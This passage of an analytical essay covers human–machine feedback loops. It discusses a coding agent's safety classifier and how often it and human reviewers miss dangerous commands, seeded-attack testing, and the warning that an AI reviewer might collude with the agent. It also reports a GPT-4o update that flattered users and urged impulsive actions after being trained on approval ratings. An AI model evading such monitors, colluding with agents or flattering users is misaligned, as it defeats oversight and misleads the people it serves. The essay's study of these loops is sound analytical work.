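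Simon Willison, an independent software writer, agrees that automatic checking is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the classifier still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. Adding a human reviewer after the classifier would have helped very little, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, and the usual method of multiplying the two miss rates would have made the combination look safer than it was.

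Attackers can also search for what a classifier misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that tests such systems, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

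Naito objects that a probabilistic system which checks another must itself be checked. The same is true of human reviewers, whose judgement is also probabilistic and who performed much worse in the experiment, so the objection is a reason to test every reviewer, human or AI, with seeded errors. Naito also objects that a person who signs off on the checking system's results is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. This is a serious legal and institutional problem wherever a named person is accountable.

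Such testing takes much less work than reviewing everything. About 140 seeded faults are enough to measure a miss rate near 10 per cent to within 5 percentage points, whether the agents take a thousand actions a day or a million. But the number of missed faults still grows with the number of actions. If agents take a million actions a day, one in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier misses 11 per cent of those, it misses 11 dangerous actions a day. The test results also apply only to the kinds of fault tested. An AI reviewer built on a similar model to the agent may have the same blind spots, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that the two might even collude.

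Detecting a fault helps only if someone or something then corrects it. In 31 per cent of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Claude Code's classifier blocks the action instead of only flagging it, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user to approve commands. The user then takes over a session that has already gone wrong, possibly after hours without having to judge any commands.

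Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to working systems. Fewer requests would probably help reviewers concentrate, but about five in six of the testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before fatigue could explain much. Reviewers also need enough time for each decision, and enough information about what the action will do, to have a realistic chance of spotting a problem.

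## When the machine learns from the people it influences

Automatic checking in Claude Code changes how people work with the agent, and their new habits may shape the next version. Loops of this kind have four steps:

1. A company trains a model on records of what people do.
2. The company uses the model to make decisions, such as which video to show or what interest rate to charge.
3. People respond, and some of them act differently from how they would have acted otherwise.
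4. The company adds these responses to its records and retrains the model.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the outcome. When one person and one machine adapt to each other, each may respond within seconds, but a retraining loop can take months and involve millions of people.

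### When repeated retraining settles

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining chooses the θ with the lowest average loss on the latest data, where the loss measures how bad a prediction is. Whether repeated retraining settles depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε measures how strongly people react. If the parameters change by a distance d, the population's data shift by at most εd. The shift is the smallest average distance that one would have to move the data points to turn the old population into the new one.
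- The smoothness β limits how abruptly the loss changes. The slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β for each unit of change in θ or in the data.
- The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. Its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

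Two models that differ by d produce populations that differ by at most εd. That difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. The slope changes by at least γ per unit of change in the parameters, so the best parameters move by at most βεd/γ to bring it back to zero. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

Suppose a video service predicts how many hours a day its viewers will watch and queues up that much material. Viewers who see a queue of θ hours watch 1 + 0.8θ hours on average. If y is the time watched and the loss is ½(y − θ)², the slope of the loss with respect to θ is θ − y. This slope changes by 1 for each unit change in θ or y, so β and γ are both 1. Retraining converges if ε is below 1, and here ε is 0.8.

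The first model learns from people who have never had a queue, so it predicts 1 hour. Viewers then watch 1.8 hours, the second model predicts 1.8, and viewers watch 2.44. Later predictions rise through 2.95 and 3.36 towards 5, where the prediction equals the hours watched because 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. The loop is stable, but people end up watching five times as much as they would without it.

The company's accuracy figures would not show this. The first model's prediction is off by 0.8 hours and the second's by 0.64, and the error keeps shrinking as viewers move further from where they began. At 5 hours, the average prediction is exactly right.

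| Sensitivity ε | Stable prediction | Rounds to cover 95% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.56 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 59 |
| 1 | none | grows by 1 every round |

The sensitivity acts as the gain of this loop. It could rise by a quarter from 0.8 before the stable point disappeared. Small changes in sensitivity have large effects well before that. For example, raising it from 0.8 to 0.85 moves the stable point from 5 to 6.7 hours.

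Delay matters less here than it did for the bather in the shower. If the company always trains on data one round old, the distance from the stable point shrinks by about 11 per cent a round instead of 20, but the loop still converges. It converges with any fixed delay, because a signal that returns smaller at every frequency dies out however late it arrives. However, delay makes a harmful drift take longer to show.

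People may also react against a prediction. Suppose an app forecasts how busy a shortcut will be, from 0 to 1, and every driver takes the shortcut if the forecast is below ½ and avoids it otherwise. Each time the app is retrained on the resulting traffic, its forecast flips between 0 and 1, and it never settles. Perdomo and colleagues use an example like this to show that a stable point may not exist when people's response jumps at a threshold.

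Retraining in smaller steps can help with this kind of overshoot. If the response is 1 − 1.5θ, full retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by −1.5 each time, so the model diverges. Moving only halfway to the new best model multiplies the distance by −0.25, so the model converges quickly. Smaller steps do not help when people reinforce the prediction too strongly. With a response of 1 + 1.2θ, a step of any size moves the model further from the stable point.

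### The most accurate model can be worse for people

At a stable point, retraining no longer changes the model, but another model might still have a lower error once people have reacted to it. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest such error performatively optimal, and illustrate the difference with a biased coin.

A numerical version of the example has two groups of people. If there were no model, 70 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B would say yes. The model predicts 0.5 + θ for group A and 0.5 − θ for group B, and its predictions move the true probabilities by 0.2θ in the same directions.

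| | Prediction for A | What A then does | Mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model makes exaggerated predictions. The exaggeration adds a little error, but it also pushes each group towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which reduces the error by more. The model is "optimal" in that it minimises the company's prediction error, which doesn't measure whether people are better off.

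In general, if the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart. Finding the optimal model is harder. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that, under an additional assumption about how populations mix, the optimization problem has only one minimum if ε is below γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining.

These results assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same population both times. Habits and outside events both break this assumption. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, allow for outside events by letting a share α of the data come from a source that the model does not influence but which may drift by itself. The condition for retraining becomes

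ε < γ/((1 − α)β),

where α is the smallest such share in any round. Uninfluenced data therefore make the loop more stable.

They also reduce the drift. If a quarter of the video service's data came from viewers without a queue, the average response would be 1 + 0.6θ, and retraining would settle at 2.5 hours instead of 5. Viewers with a queue would then watch 3 hours. A company could create such a group on purpose, and comparing it with everyone else would also show how much the model influences people. But the model would be less accurate, since 2.5 hours is wrong for both groups.

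When the outside source drifts, the stable point moves and retraining lags behind it. If each round covers 40 per cent of the remaining distance and the stable point moves by 0.1 a round, the model eventually trails it by 0.25. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from this lag is at most proportional to the starting error plus the total distance the stable point travels. Frequent retraining therefore works for slow drift but not for rapid, unpredictable change.

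Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory with a simulated lender. The applicants' financial details came from a real credit data set, but a formula determined how applicants changed those details to get a better score. The simulation can check the mathematics, but it does not measure ε for real applicants, and without that measurement a lender cannot tell how close its loop is to the limit.

### A recommender with a single reader

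Recommender systems connect several of these loops. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes users, the recommender and content creators as three parts of one system. If the recommender is less accurate for some group of users, they see less relevant items and engage less, which gives it less data to learn from. Creators who attract attention early get more promotion, and others copy the formats that succeed. Better prediction would not remove all of these effects, because items at the top of a list get most of the attention even when all the items have nearly equal scores.

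Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, reduced the problem to one reader and one issue. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) counts theirs among the first models of the full loop. The reader's opinion o lies between −1 and 1 and starts at a prejudice o₀. At each step, the reader sees one article with position p, which is either +1 or −1, and then

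o(t+1) = a o₀ + b o(t) + c p(t).

The weights a, b and c, for prejudice, memory and news, add up to 1. The reader clicks with probability (1 + op)/2, so agreeable headlines get more clicks. The recommender tracks which side has the higher click rate, and shows that side with probability 1 − q and the other side with probability q.

In simulations, one side nearly always came to dominate. The reader's opinion then settles on average at

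[a o₀ ± c(1 − 2q)]/(a + c),

with a plus sign if +1 dominates and a minus sign if −1 does. The table uses the weights from one of Rossi and colleagues' simulations (a = c = 0.15 and b = 0.7) and a reader with a mild prejudice of 0.3.

| Chance q of showing the less-clicked side | Opinion and click rate if +1 dominates | Opinion and click rate if −1 dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60, 77% | −0.30, 64% |
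| 0.25 | 0.40, 60% | −0.10, 53% |
| 0.5 (random) | 0.15, 50% | 0.15, 50% |

A few early clicks can determine which side of the issue the same reader ends up on. Both outcomes are possible unless the prejudice is stronger than (c/a)(1 − 2q), which is 0.9 in the first row. The loop is stable in either case, so checking only whether opinions settle would not reveal a problem.

More randomness reduces both the distortion and the number of clicks. Raising q from 0.05 to 0.25 lowers the reader's opinion from 0.45 above the random-news value to 0.25 above it, and cuts the gain in clicks over random news from 27 percentage points to 10. An operator paid by the click therefore has a reason to keep q low.

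Rossi and colleagues assumed that every headline influences the reader, whether or not the reader clicks on it. The reader's preference for agreeable news therefore affects opinion only through what the recommender shows next. They consider the assumption conservative, because the bias would be stronger if only the articles people clicked influenced them. They based their equations on earlier work in psychology and sociology, and studied the model by analysis and simulation, without data from users of a news service. They acknowledge that later research has played down the original worry about "filter bubbles", in which personalisation cuts people off from other views.

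### Too much weight on engagement

*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) extends this model to many users who influence one another and hold opinions on several related topics. The recommender minimises a running cost, which falls when recommendations agree with users' opinions. This agreement is a stand-in for engagement. The cost rises with extreme opinions, strong recommendations, large differences between what neighbours see, and shifts away from the opinions people would hold without recommendations.

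The central condition is easiest to see with one user and one topic. Let x be the user's opinion, measured from where it would settle without recommendations, and u the position the system recommends. Apart from the term for neighbours, the cost per unit of time is

P x² − W x u + R u²,

where W is the weight on engagement, R the penalty on strong recommendations, and P the combined penalty on extreme and displaced opinions. For a given opinion, the cheapest recommendation is u = Wx/(2R), which leaves a cost of (P − W²/(4R))x². Moderate opinions are cheaper than extreme ones only if

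P > W²/(4R).

Doubling the weight on engagement therefore requires four times the penalty on extreme opinions. Mariano and Frasca also give a version of the condition that is sufficient for a whole network, using the largest engagement weight and the smallest penalties.

A simplified form of one of their examples shows what can happen at the boundary. Suppose the opinion follows dx/dt = −2x + u, and the weights are P = 9, W = 6 and R = 1. The cost is then (3x − u)². The recommender can reduce this to zero, which is optimal by the operator's measure, by always choosing u = 3x. But the user's opinion then follows dx/dt = x and grows without limit.

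Their other examples fail in different ways. In one, with the lowest-cost recommendations, extreme opinions on one topic add nothing to the cost and extreme opinions on another reduce it. The best policy then lets opinions on the first topic grow without limit. In another, the recommender can get ever closer to a minimum cost that no policy reaches. But breaking the condition does not always cause instability. With P = 1, W = 2 and R = 1, the example above is also on the boundary, but the recommender chooses u = x and the opinion returns to zero.

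In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca add a penalty C on the gap between a recommendation and the user's present opinion. With one user, the condition becomes

P + C > (W + 2C)²/(4(R + C)).

Multiplying this out shows that the new penalty helps only if W is less than P + R. The penalty discourages recommendations that are too extreme for the user, but, like the engagement term, it also rewards agreeing with what the user already thinks.

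If the weights satisfy the condition, standard methods give a controller that makes opinions converge. In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), Mariano and Frasca first calculate the best resting point and then the feedback that leads to it. The ideal controller may need data on everyone's opinion for each recommendation, so they also design controllers that use only part of the network. They illustrate the resulting loss of performance on a simulated social network.

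None of these results is based on data from real users. In the models, the recommender has access to people's opinions on every topic, and the strength of people's influence on one another is known and constant. The recommender can also suggest an arbitrarily extreme position, and opinions have no upper limit. Unlimited growth is therefore best read as a drift towards extremes, where the equations stop being realistic. The condition is most useful for checking a proposed objective, because an objective that fails it may favour extreme opinions even in this simple setting.

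### A steady total can hide unequal outcomes

Suppose a thousand readers in Rossi and colleagues' model have no prejudice. With the weights used in the table and q at 0.05, about half would settle near 0.45 and the rest near −0.45. Their average opinion would stay close to zero, so an operator who watched only that average would see no effect.

Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018), in *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles*, found a related problem in systems that control a population on purpose. A central controller sends everyone the same signal, such as a price, and measures only their total use of some resource. In one example, ten agents share a resource that five should be using at any time. Each agent decides at random, with probabilities that depend on the signal:

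| Signal | Agents 1 to 5 | Agents 6 to 10 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above 5 | 97% each | 3% each | 5 |
| Between 1 and 5 | 2% each | 3% each | 0.25 |
| Well below 1 | 2% each | 98% each | 5 |

A high signal and a low one both meet the target, but they give the resource to different agents. The controller in the example adds up past errors, so once the total meets the target on average, nothing systematically pushes the signal to the other end of its range.

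Fioravanti and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations with the controller's internal state starting at 50 or at −50. The average total was on target, but an individual agent's share of the resource depended entirely on the controller's starting state, not on anything the agent did. Nobody could have discovered this problem from the total.

They then made the controller's memory of the starting state fade by 1 per cent a step. The effect of the starting state disappeared in the long run, but the total no longer quite reached its target. Their theorem shows more generally that if people choose among a finite number of actions and a controller accumulates error without forgetting, then under mild conditions no one can guarantee that individuals' long-run averages are independent of the starting state. The conditions hold whenever all the quantities are rational numbers, as they are in an ordinary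 digital computer.

*Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to AI systems that companies retrain on people's combined responses. It distinguishes equal treatment, which concerns one pass round the loop, from equal impact, which concerns long-run averages. For example, a lender might offer $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted. This treats all applicants the same, but people in a poorer group default more often on a loan of that size, and the lender then stops lending to those who default. Limits of three times each person's salary would treat people differently, but might let the poorer group repay, build a credit history and eventually do as well as the others.

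The lender is hypothetical, and actual outcomes would depend on how people repaid. The distinction still matters for regulation, because an audit of single decisions cannot detect unequal long-run effects. Zhou and colleagues note that the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act already required developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to address biased outputs that are fed back as inputs. One practical check is to run the whole loop from several starting states and compare the outcomes for individuals. *humancompatible.interconnect* (2025) describes software for testing such long-run properties, including when several AI systems feed into one another.

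### Evidence from people

The best experimental evidence that biases can pass from people to machines and back comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). In experiments with 1,401 participants, interacting with AI systems changed people's judgements and increased their biases, often without their noticing. Their biases increased significantly more than when people interacted with other people. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference both to AI systems' tendency to amplify the biases in their data and to people regarding an AI system's judgement differently from a person's.

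A small calculation shows how the two causes work together. Suppose people have a bias b of their own, an AI system trained on their judgements multiplies their bias by m, and people move a fraction s of the way from their own judgement to the system's. If each generation of the system learns from the people the previous one influenced, their bias settles at

(1 − s)b/(1 − sm),

as long as sm is below 1. If m is 1, the bias stays at b, however much people trust the system. If m is 2 and s is 0.3, it settles at 1.75b. If m is 2 and s is 0.5, it grows without limit. Reducing either number would help, so a developer can work on the system's amplification even if people's trust is hard to change.

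Experiments of this kind establish that each link in the loop exists. They can't show where a product would settle after years of retraining, because both s and m could change as people get used to the product and developers correct it.

In a commercial case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model try to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

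The training rewards were partly at fault. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the effect stronger.

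The ratings were a biased sensor, like the bather's cold hand, because a thumbs-up measures whether an answer pleased someone, not whether it helped them.

OpenAI's tests did not catch this before release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that testers were told to look at tone and style but were given no specific instructions about flattery. Some said the model seemed slightly "off", but users who tried both versions generally preferred the new one, and this persuaded the company to go ahead. Like the ratings, these comparisons measure what users like, so they shared the same bias and were unlikely to expose it, whereas the testers' vague unease was more independent evidence.

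The case shows that learning from user feedback can contribute to flattery in a widely used product, but it is weaker evidence about the complete loop. Several changes arrived together, and the explanation comes from the company responsible. The update also lasted only a few days, probably too short a time for users to change and for their changed behaviour to shape another round of training. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025), so a full cycle would normally take months.

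Research suggests that flattery can change users too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science in 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers were common among leading AI models. According to the summary of the results in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, such answers could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts. They also increased people's trust in the model, preference for it and dependence on it. The study's title refers to intentions, and someone who feels less inclined to apologise may still do so.

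If both findings hold outside these settings, the loop reinforces itself, because flattery earns approval and training on approval produces more flattery. OpenAI responded by giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but people who come to trust and prefer a flattering model may report being satisfied with it for a long time. A safer target would be a result that flattery does not improve, such as whether a user settled the dispute they asked about. Such results are hard to train on. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that recommenders are already hard to optimise for long-term outcomes because the data are sparse and arrive late.

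## Guarantees that need no accurate model of the person

Most of the stability calculations so far depend on estimates of how people respond. Control engineers can sometimes avoid these estimates by bounding what a person might do instead of predicting it. Small gain methods limit how strongly the person may respond, and passivity methods limit how much energy the person may add. Reachability methods leave the person free to do anything until the machine is about to reach a state from which it can't be saved.

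### Small gain

In this method, a component's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify any signal, whatever the signal's frequency or size. Let ‖e‖ be the overall size of a signal, found by adding up its square over time and taking the root. Suppose a person's control movement c satisfies ‖c‖ ≤ γ_H‖e‖, where e is the error, and the machine's output y satisfies ‖y‖ ≤ γ_G‖c‖. If r is the target, then e = r − y, so

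‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + γ_H γ_G ‖e‖, and therefore ‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖/(1 − γ_H γ_G).

The error stays bounded if γ_H γ_G is below 1, where γ_H is the person's gain and γ_G is the gain of the rest of the loop. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, derived conditions of this kind for components that can be nonlinear and change over time. The person may therefore react late, ignore small errors or change tactics halfway through. A fixed delay does not affect the condition, because it does not change a signal's size. The person's remnant is treated as a disturbance from outside the loop.

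If γ_H is 2 and γ_G is 0.4, the product is 0.8, which is below 1, so the loop is stable. But the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most five times the size of the target signal, which is useless for tracking. Anyone who tracks well violates the condition, because in the crossover model one pass around the loop amplifies slow signals. The method suits loops in which the person's influence is weak, and the convergence condition for retraining uses the same reasoning.

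The bound on the person also has to cover everything they might do. Dyck, Jazayeri and Tavakoli, in *Is the Human Operator in a Teleoperation System Passive?*, measured how stiffly one man's arm resisted a robot handle. Forward stiffness was 237 to 346 newtons per metre when he relaxed and 431 to 1,038 when he tried to hold still. For slow movements, a small-gain guarantee based on the relaxed arm would allow the handle to give way by up to 2.9 millimetres per newton. Covering the stiffest grip would lower that limit to less than 1 millimetre per newton. A handle that moves freely cannot satisfy the small-gain condition, because a steady force moves it without limit.

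### Passivity

A component with input u and output y is passive if

E₀ + ∫ y u dt ≥ 0

at all times, where the integral runs from the start to the present and E₀ is the energy stored at the start. For an arm, u can be the velocity of the hand and y the force with which the arm resists, so that yu is the power flowing into the arm. A passive arm can return energy, as a spring does, but never more than it has received and stored.

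If two passive components form a loop, any energy that leaves one enters the other, so the total cannot grow. The loop is therefore stable, and with some damping its motion dies out. An equivalent explanation for linear components is that each shifts a wave by at most 90 degrees, so the two together shift it by at most 180 degrees, and the loop is stable however high the gain.

Take an arm with mass m, damping b and stiffness k, holding a handle that simulates a spring of stiffness K. The position x of the hand follows

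m d²x/dt² + b dx/dt + (k + K)x = 0,

which settles for all positive values of m, b, k and K. The designer does not need to know how heavy or stiff the arm is. Small gain would reject most of these combinations.

Hogan (1989), in *Controlling impedance at the man/machine interface*, reviewed experiments and concluded that the arm responds to a machine as a passive object would, even though muscles produce energy and reflexes are themselves feedback loops. Many designers of remote manipulators have since assumed a passive operator.

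### When people are not passive

Dyck and colleagues tested the assumption in two tasks. In one, the man relaxed while the robot moved his hand by a few millimetres. In the other, he tried to keep his hand in place while the robot pushed it with a force of 2 or 5 newtons. His arm was passive in all five trials when he relaxed. When he tried to keep his hand in place, his arm was active, meaning not passive, in all five trials at 2 newtons and in two of the five at 5 newtons.

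His reaction time of about 0.15 seconds explains this. Until he reacted, the push moved his arm and put energy into it. He then used his muscles to bring his hand back, which put energy into the robot. A strong push delivered more energy than he later returned, and a weak push delivered less.

The result for the relaxed arm depends on a choice in the analysis. Dyck and colleagues treated part of the measured stiffness as measurement error and left it out, although it always counts against passivity. This part was below 5 per cent in tests with real springs but sometimes exceeded 25 per cent for the arm. Including it wherever it exceeded 5 per cent would make 13 of the 15 trials active, which must include at least three of the relaxed ones.

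Jazayeri, Dyck and Tavakoli, in *Stability Analysis of Teleoperation Systems under Strictly Passive and Non-passive Operator*, avoided this problem by adding up force times velocity directly. Their single participant, also a man, absorbed energy in all five trials in which he relaxed and supplied it in all four in which he followed a moving dot. They express the difference as an excess or shortage of passivity, which is equivalent to positive or negative damping. The relaxed arm had an excess of about 11 newton-seconds per metre, and the moving arm had a shortage of about 27.

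A machine can make up for a known shortage of passivity in the person. If the person is equivalent to a negative damping of a, a machine with at least that much damping at every frequency keeps the pair passive. To cover a shortage of 27 newton-seconds per metre, the handle would have to resist with 5.4 newtons when the hand moved at 0.2 metres per second. This is probably more than stability requires, because the energy total includes the energy of movements planned in advance, which are outside inputs and cannot make the loop unstable. Only the part of the person's force that responds to the machine can do that.

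Whether a person's arm is passive also depends on which signals are used. Some designs transmit the hand's position instead of its velocity, so Shahbazi, Atashzar and colleagues (2018) studied 12 people with relaxed arms in *Position-Force Domain Passivity of the Human Arm in Telerobotic Systems*. In their model, the arm is passive for force and velocity at every frequency, but for force and position only below √(k/m) radians per second, where k is stiffness and m is mass. With a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre and a mass of 1.7 kilograms, the limit is about 2 cycles per second. The trials confirmed that the arm is not passive at some frequencies when position is the signal.

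According to *Improved Stability of Haptic Human-Robot Interfaces using Measurement of Human Arm Stiffness*, by Gallagher, Gao and Ueda, people tend to stiffen their arms to steady a device, which can make the combined system less stable. *Tool Compensation and User Strategy during Human-Robot Teleoperation* (2024) notes that a device and the person holding it are generally more passive together than the device is alone. Both can be true because a hand adds damping as well as stiffness, and the outcome depends on the device.

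*Linearity, Time Invariance, and Passivity of a Novice Person in Human Teleoperation* (Black and Salcudean, 2025) tested a person in place of the remote robot. A novice wearing a headset saw a virtual ultrasound probe and tried to keep a real one aligned with it. In practice a remote expert would move the virtual probe, but in the experiment a computer did. All 12 participants behaved passively, with the virtual probe's motion as the input and the participant's motion as the output.

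"Energy" here is only the product of those two signals, and it is positive whenever the person moves roughly in step with the probe. The experimenters kept the movements below about 0.63 cycles per second, slow enough to follow, and participants tracked them closely, so a passive result was almost certain. Black and Salcudean estimate that passivity holds up to 4.6 cycles per second, extrapolating to more than seven times the highest frequency tested. They also assume a willing and attentive follower. The result is encouraging for guided ultrasound, but it does not contradict the earlier experiments, which measured physical energy at the hand.

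### Remote manipulation with delay

In remote manipulation with force feedback, an operator moves a handle, a distant robot copies the movement, and the handle reproduces the forces on the robot. Suppose the robot presses against something with the stiffness of a spring, K, and signals take T seconds for the round trip. The operator then feels the force −Kx(t − T). If the hand moves as A sin(ωt), the delayed spring returns more energy than it receives in each cycle, by

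πKA² sin(ωT)

as long as ωT is below π. For slow movements this is equivalent to a negative damping of KT. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the handle needs 20 newton-seconds per metre of damping to compensate. The relaxed arm that Jazayeri and colleagues measured would supply about half of this, and an arm that pushes back might supply none.

Anderson and Spong (1989), in *Bilateral control of teleoperators with time delay*, used passivity to explain why existing systems became unstable and to design a control law that tolerates any delay. They tried it on a hand controller with one axis. Later engineers usually describe the method in terms of wave variables. Instead of sending velocity v and force F, each end sends a combination of them:

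p = (Bv + F)/√(2B) and q = (Bv − F)/√(2B),

where B is a constant chosen by the designer. The power passing through the handle is then

Fv = (p² − q²)/2,

so p carries energy one way and q carries it back. For example, if B is 10, the velocity is 0.2 metres per second and the force is 3 newtons, then p²/2 is 0.625 watts and q²/2 is 0.025 watts. The difference is 0.6 watts, which equals 3 × 0.2.

A fixed delay only postpones this energy's arrival, so the channel stores energy but never creates it. Polushin's *A Generalized Scattering Framework for Teleoperation with Communication Delays* explains the result in terms of small gain. A passive operator or robot sends back a wave no larger than the one it received, so each has a gain of at most 1. The delay doesn't change the size of the waves, and a little damping at either end makes them die out.

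If the delay varies, as it does over the internet, the guarantee can fail. Lozano, Chopra and Spong, in *Passivation of Force Reflecting Bilateral Teleoperators with Time Varying Delay*, show that a growing delay creates energy because it stretches the signal. If the delay grows by 0.2 seconds every second, one second of signal takes 1.25 seconds to arrive at the same strength, and so delivers 25 per cent more energy. Their remedy is to multiply the arriving signal by a factor f with

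f² ≤ 1 − dT/dt.

Here f can be at most 0.89. The designer needs to know how fast the delay can grow but not how long it is. In simulations, a robot that had been unstable became stable.

A system that is stable under any delay can still be unpleasant or even impractical to use. Munir and Book (2001) report in *Wave-Based Teleoperation with Prediction* that performance deteriorates rapidly as the delay grows. Systems that transmit velocity also accumulate position errors, so the robot slowly drifts away from where the operator thinks it is. Polushin adds that requiring passivity is too strict for robots that follow a path precisely, because they are not passive, and too crude when the designer knows more about a component than that it is passive.

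Some designers therefore use small-gain methods when the operator may be active, meaning able to add energy to the system. Atashzar, Polushin and Patel, in *A Small-Gain Approach for Nonpassive Bilateral Telerobotic Rehabilitation*, apply them to remote physiotherapy, where the therapist may need to put energy into the patient's movement. *Stability of bilateral teleoperators with generalized projection-based force reflection algorithms* (2012) presents algorithms that modify the force sent back to the operator so that the usual limits on gain no longer apply.

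These guarantees concern the forces exchanged at the handle. An operator who also watches delayed video and corrects the errors they see closes a second, visual feedback loop, and the passivity of a relaxed arm does not guarantee that this loop is stable. The designer still needs to estimate the operator's reaction time for that loop.

### Reachability and safety filters

Reachability analysis asks from which states a machine can still avoid failure. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the edge of a road, with failure when g is negative. Let f(x,u) be the state that follows when the machine takes action u. The value of a state is then

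V(x) = min{g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u))}.

V is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it takes the safest actions from now on. If V is at least zero, the machine can still avoid failure.

A safety filter uses V to decide when to override a person. The simplest kind passes on the person's actions while V is positive and switches to the safest action when V reaches zero. The equation includes nothing about the person, because the filter can replace whatever they do. The calculation has to treat people the filter cannot override, such as other drivers, as opponents. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes the standard method, a game in which the controller maximises the margin while disturbances within stated limits minimise it.

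Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so an instant override can wait until the wall is 25 metres away. If the override takes 0.3 seconds to act and the driver might accelerate at 4 metres per second squared in the meantime, the distance rises to about 34 metres. The filter can therefore prevent a crash only if the designer has allowed for the delay. It also needs an accurate model of the car, because on a wet road with half the grip even an instant override would need 50 metres.

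Calculating V exactly becomes impractical beyond about six state variables. For a test in a racing simulator, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, therefore spent over three weeks training a neural network to estimate V from 133 measurements. The formal guarantee holds only if the estimate is valid, which they did not try to prove. They also did not treat the other cars as worst-case opponents. If they had, driving side by side would have counted as unsafe because an opponent could swerve at any moment, and the filter would have prevented all overtaking.

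### How an override disturbs the person

An abrupt override changes the controlled system without warning, as a switch of control mode does in an aircraft. During the override, the person's movements have no effect, so the person may push harder. When control returns, their hands may be in the wrong position for what the machine is now doing. If they steer back towards the boundary, the filter takes over again. As an example, Oh and colleagues mention lane-keeping systems that make a car bounce between the lane markings, which leads some drivers to switch them off. The theorem guarantees that the car stays on the road, but it doesn't rule out this bouncing.

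Their remedy is to start earlier and change less. At each step, the filter chooses the action closest to the driver's own that satisfies

Q(x,u) ≥ γV(x),

where Q(x,u) is the smallest future margin if the machine takes action u now and the safest actions afterwards, and γ is between 0 and 1. The margin may shrink by at most a fraction 1 − γ per step.

For a vehicle that can stop at once, V is its distance d from a wall. With γ = 0.9 and 30 steps a second, the filter limits the speed of approach to 3d metres per second. A driver approaching at 6 metres per second notices nothing until the wall is 2 metres away, and then the vehicle slows smoothly. The simple filter would allow full speed up to the wall.

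This smooth limit is itself a feedback loop, and delay can make it fail. If the filter uses a distance measured τ seconds ago and the driver always goes as fast as it allows, then d falls at the rate 3d(t − τ). The same equation describes the bather who adjusts the shower continuously, and it gives an overshoot once gain times delay exceeds 1/e. Here the gain is 3, so the driver hits the wall if the delay exceeds 0.12 seconds. With γ = 0.97 the filter would work with delays of up to about 0.4 seconds, but it would start to slow the same driver nearly 7 metres from the wall.

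Oh and colleagues compared the two filters in a study of 83 people. Each person drove unassisted for 5 minutes, then for 10 minutes with their assigned filter or none, then unassisted for 5 more minutes. Arrows on the screen showed how the filter was changing the driver's steering and braking.

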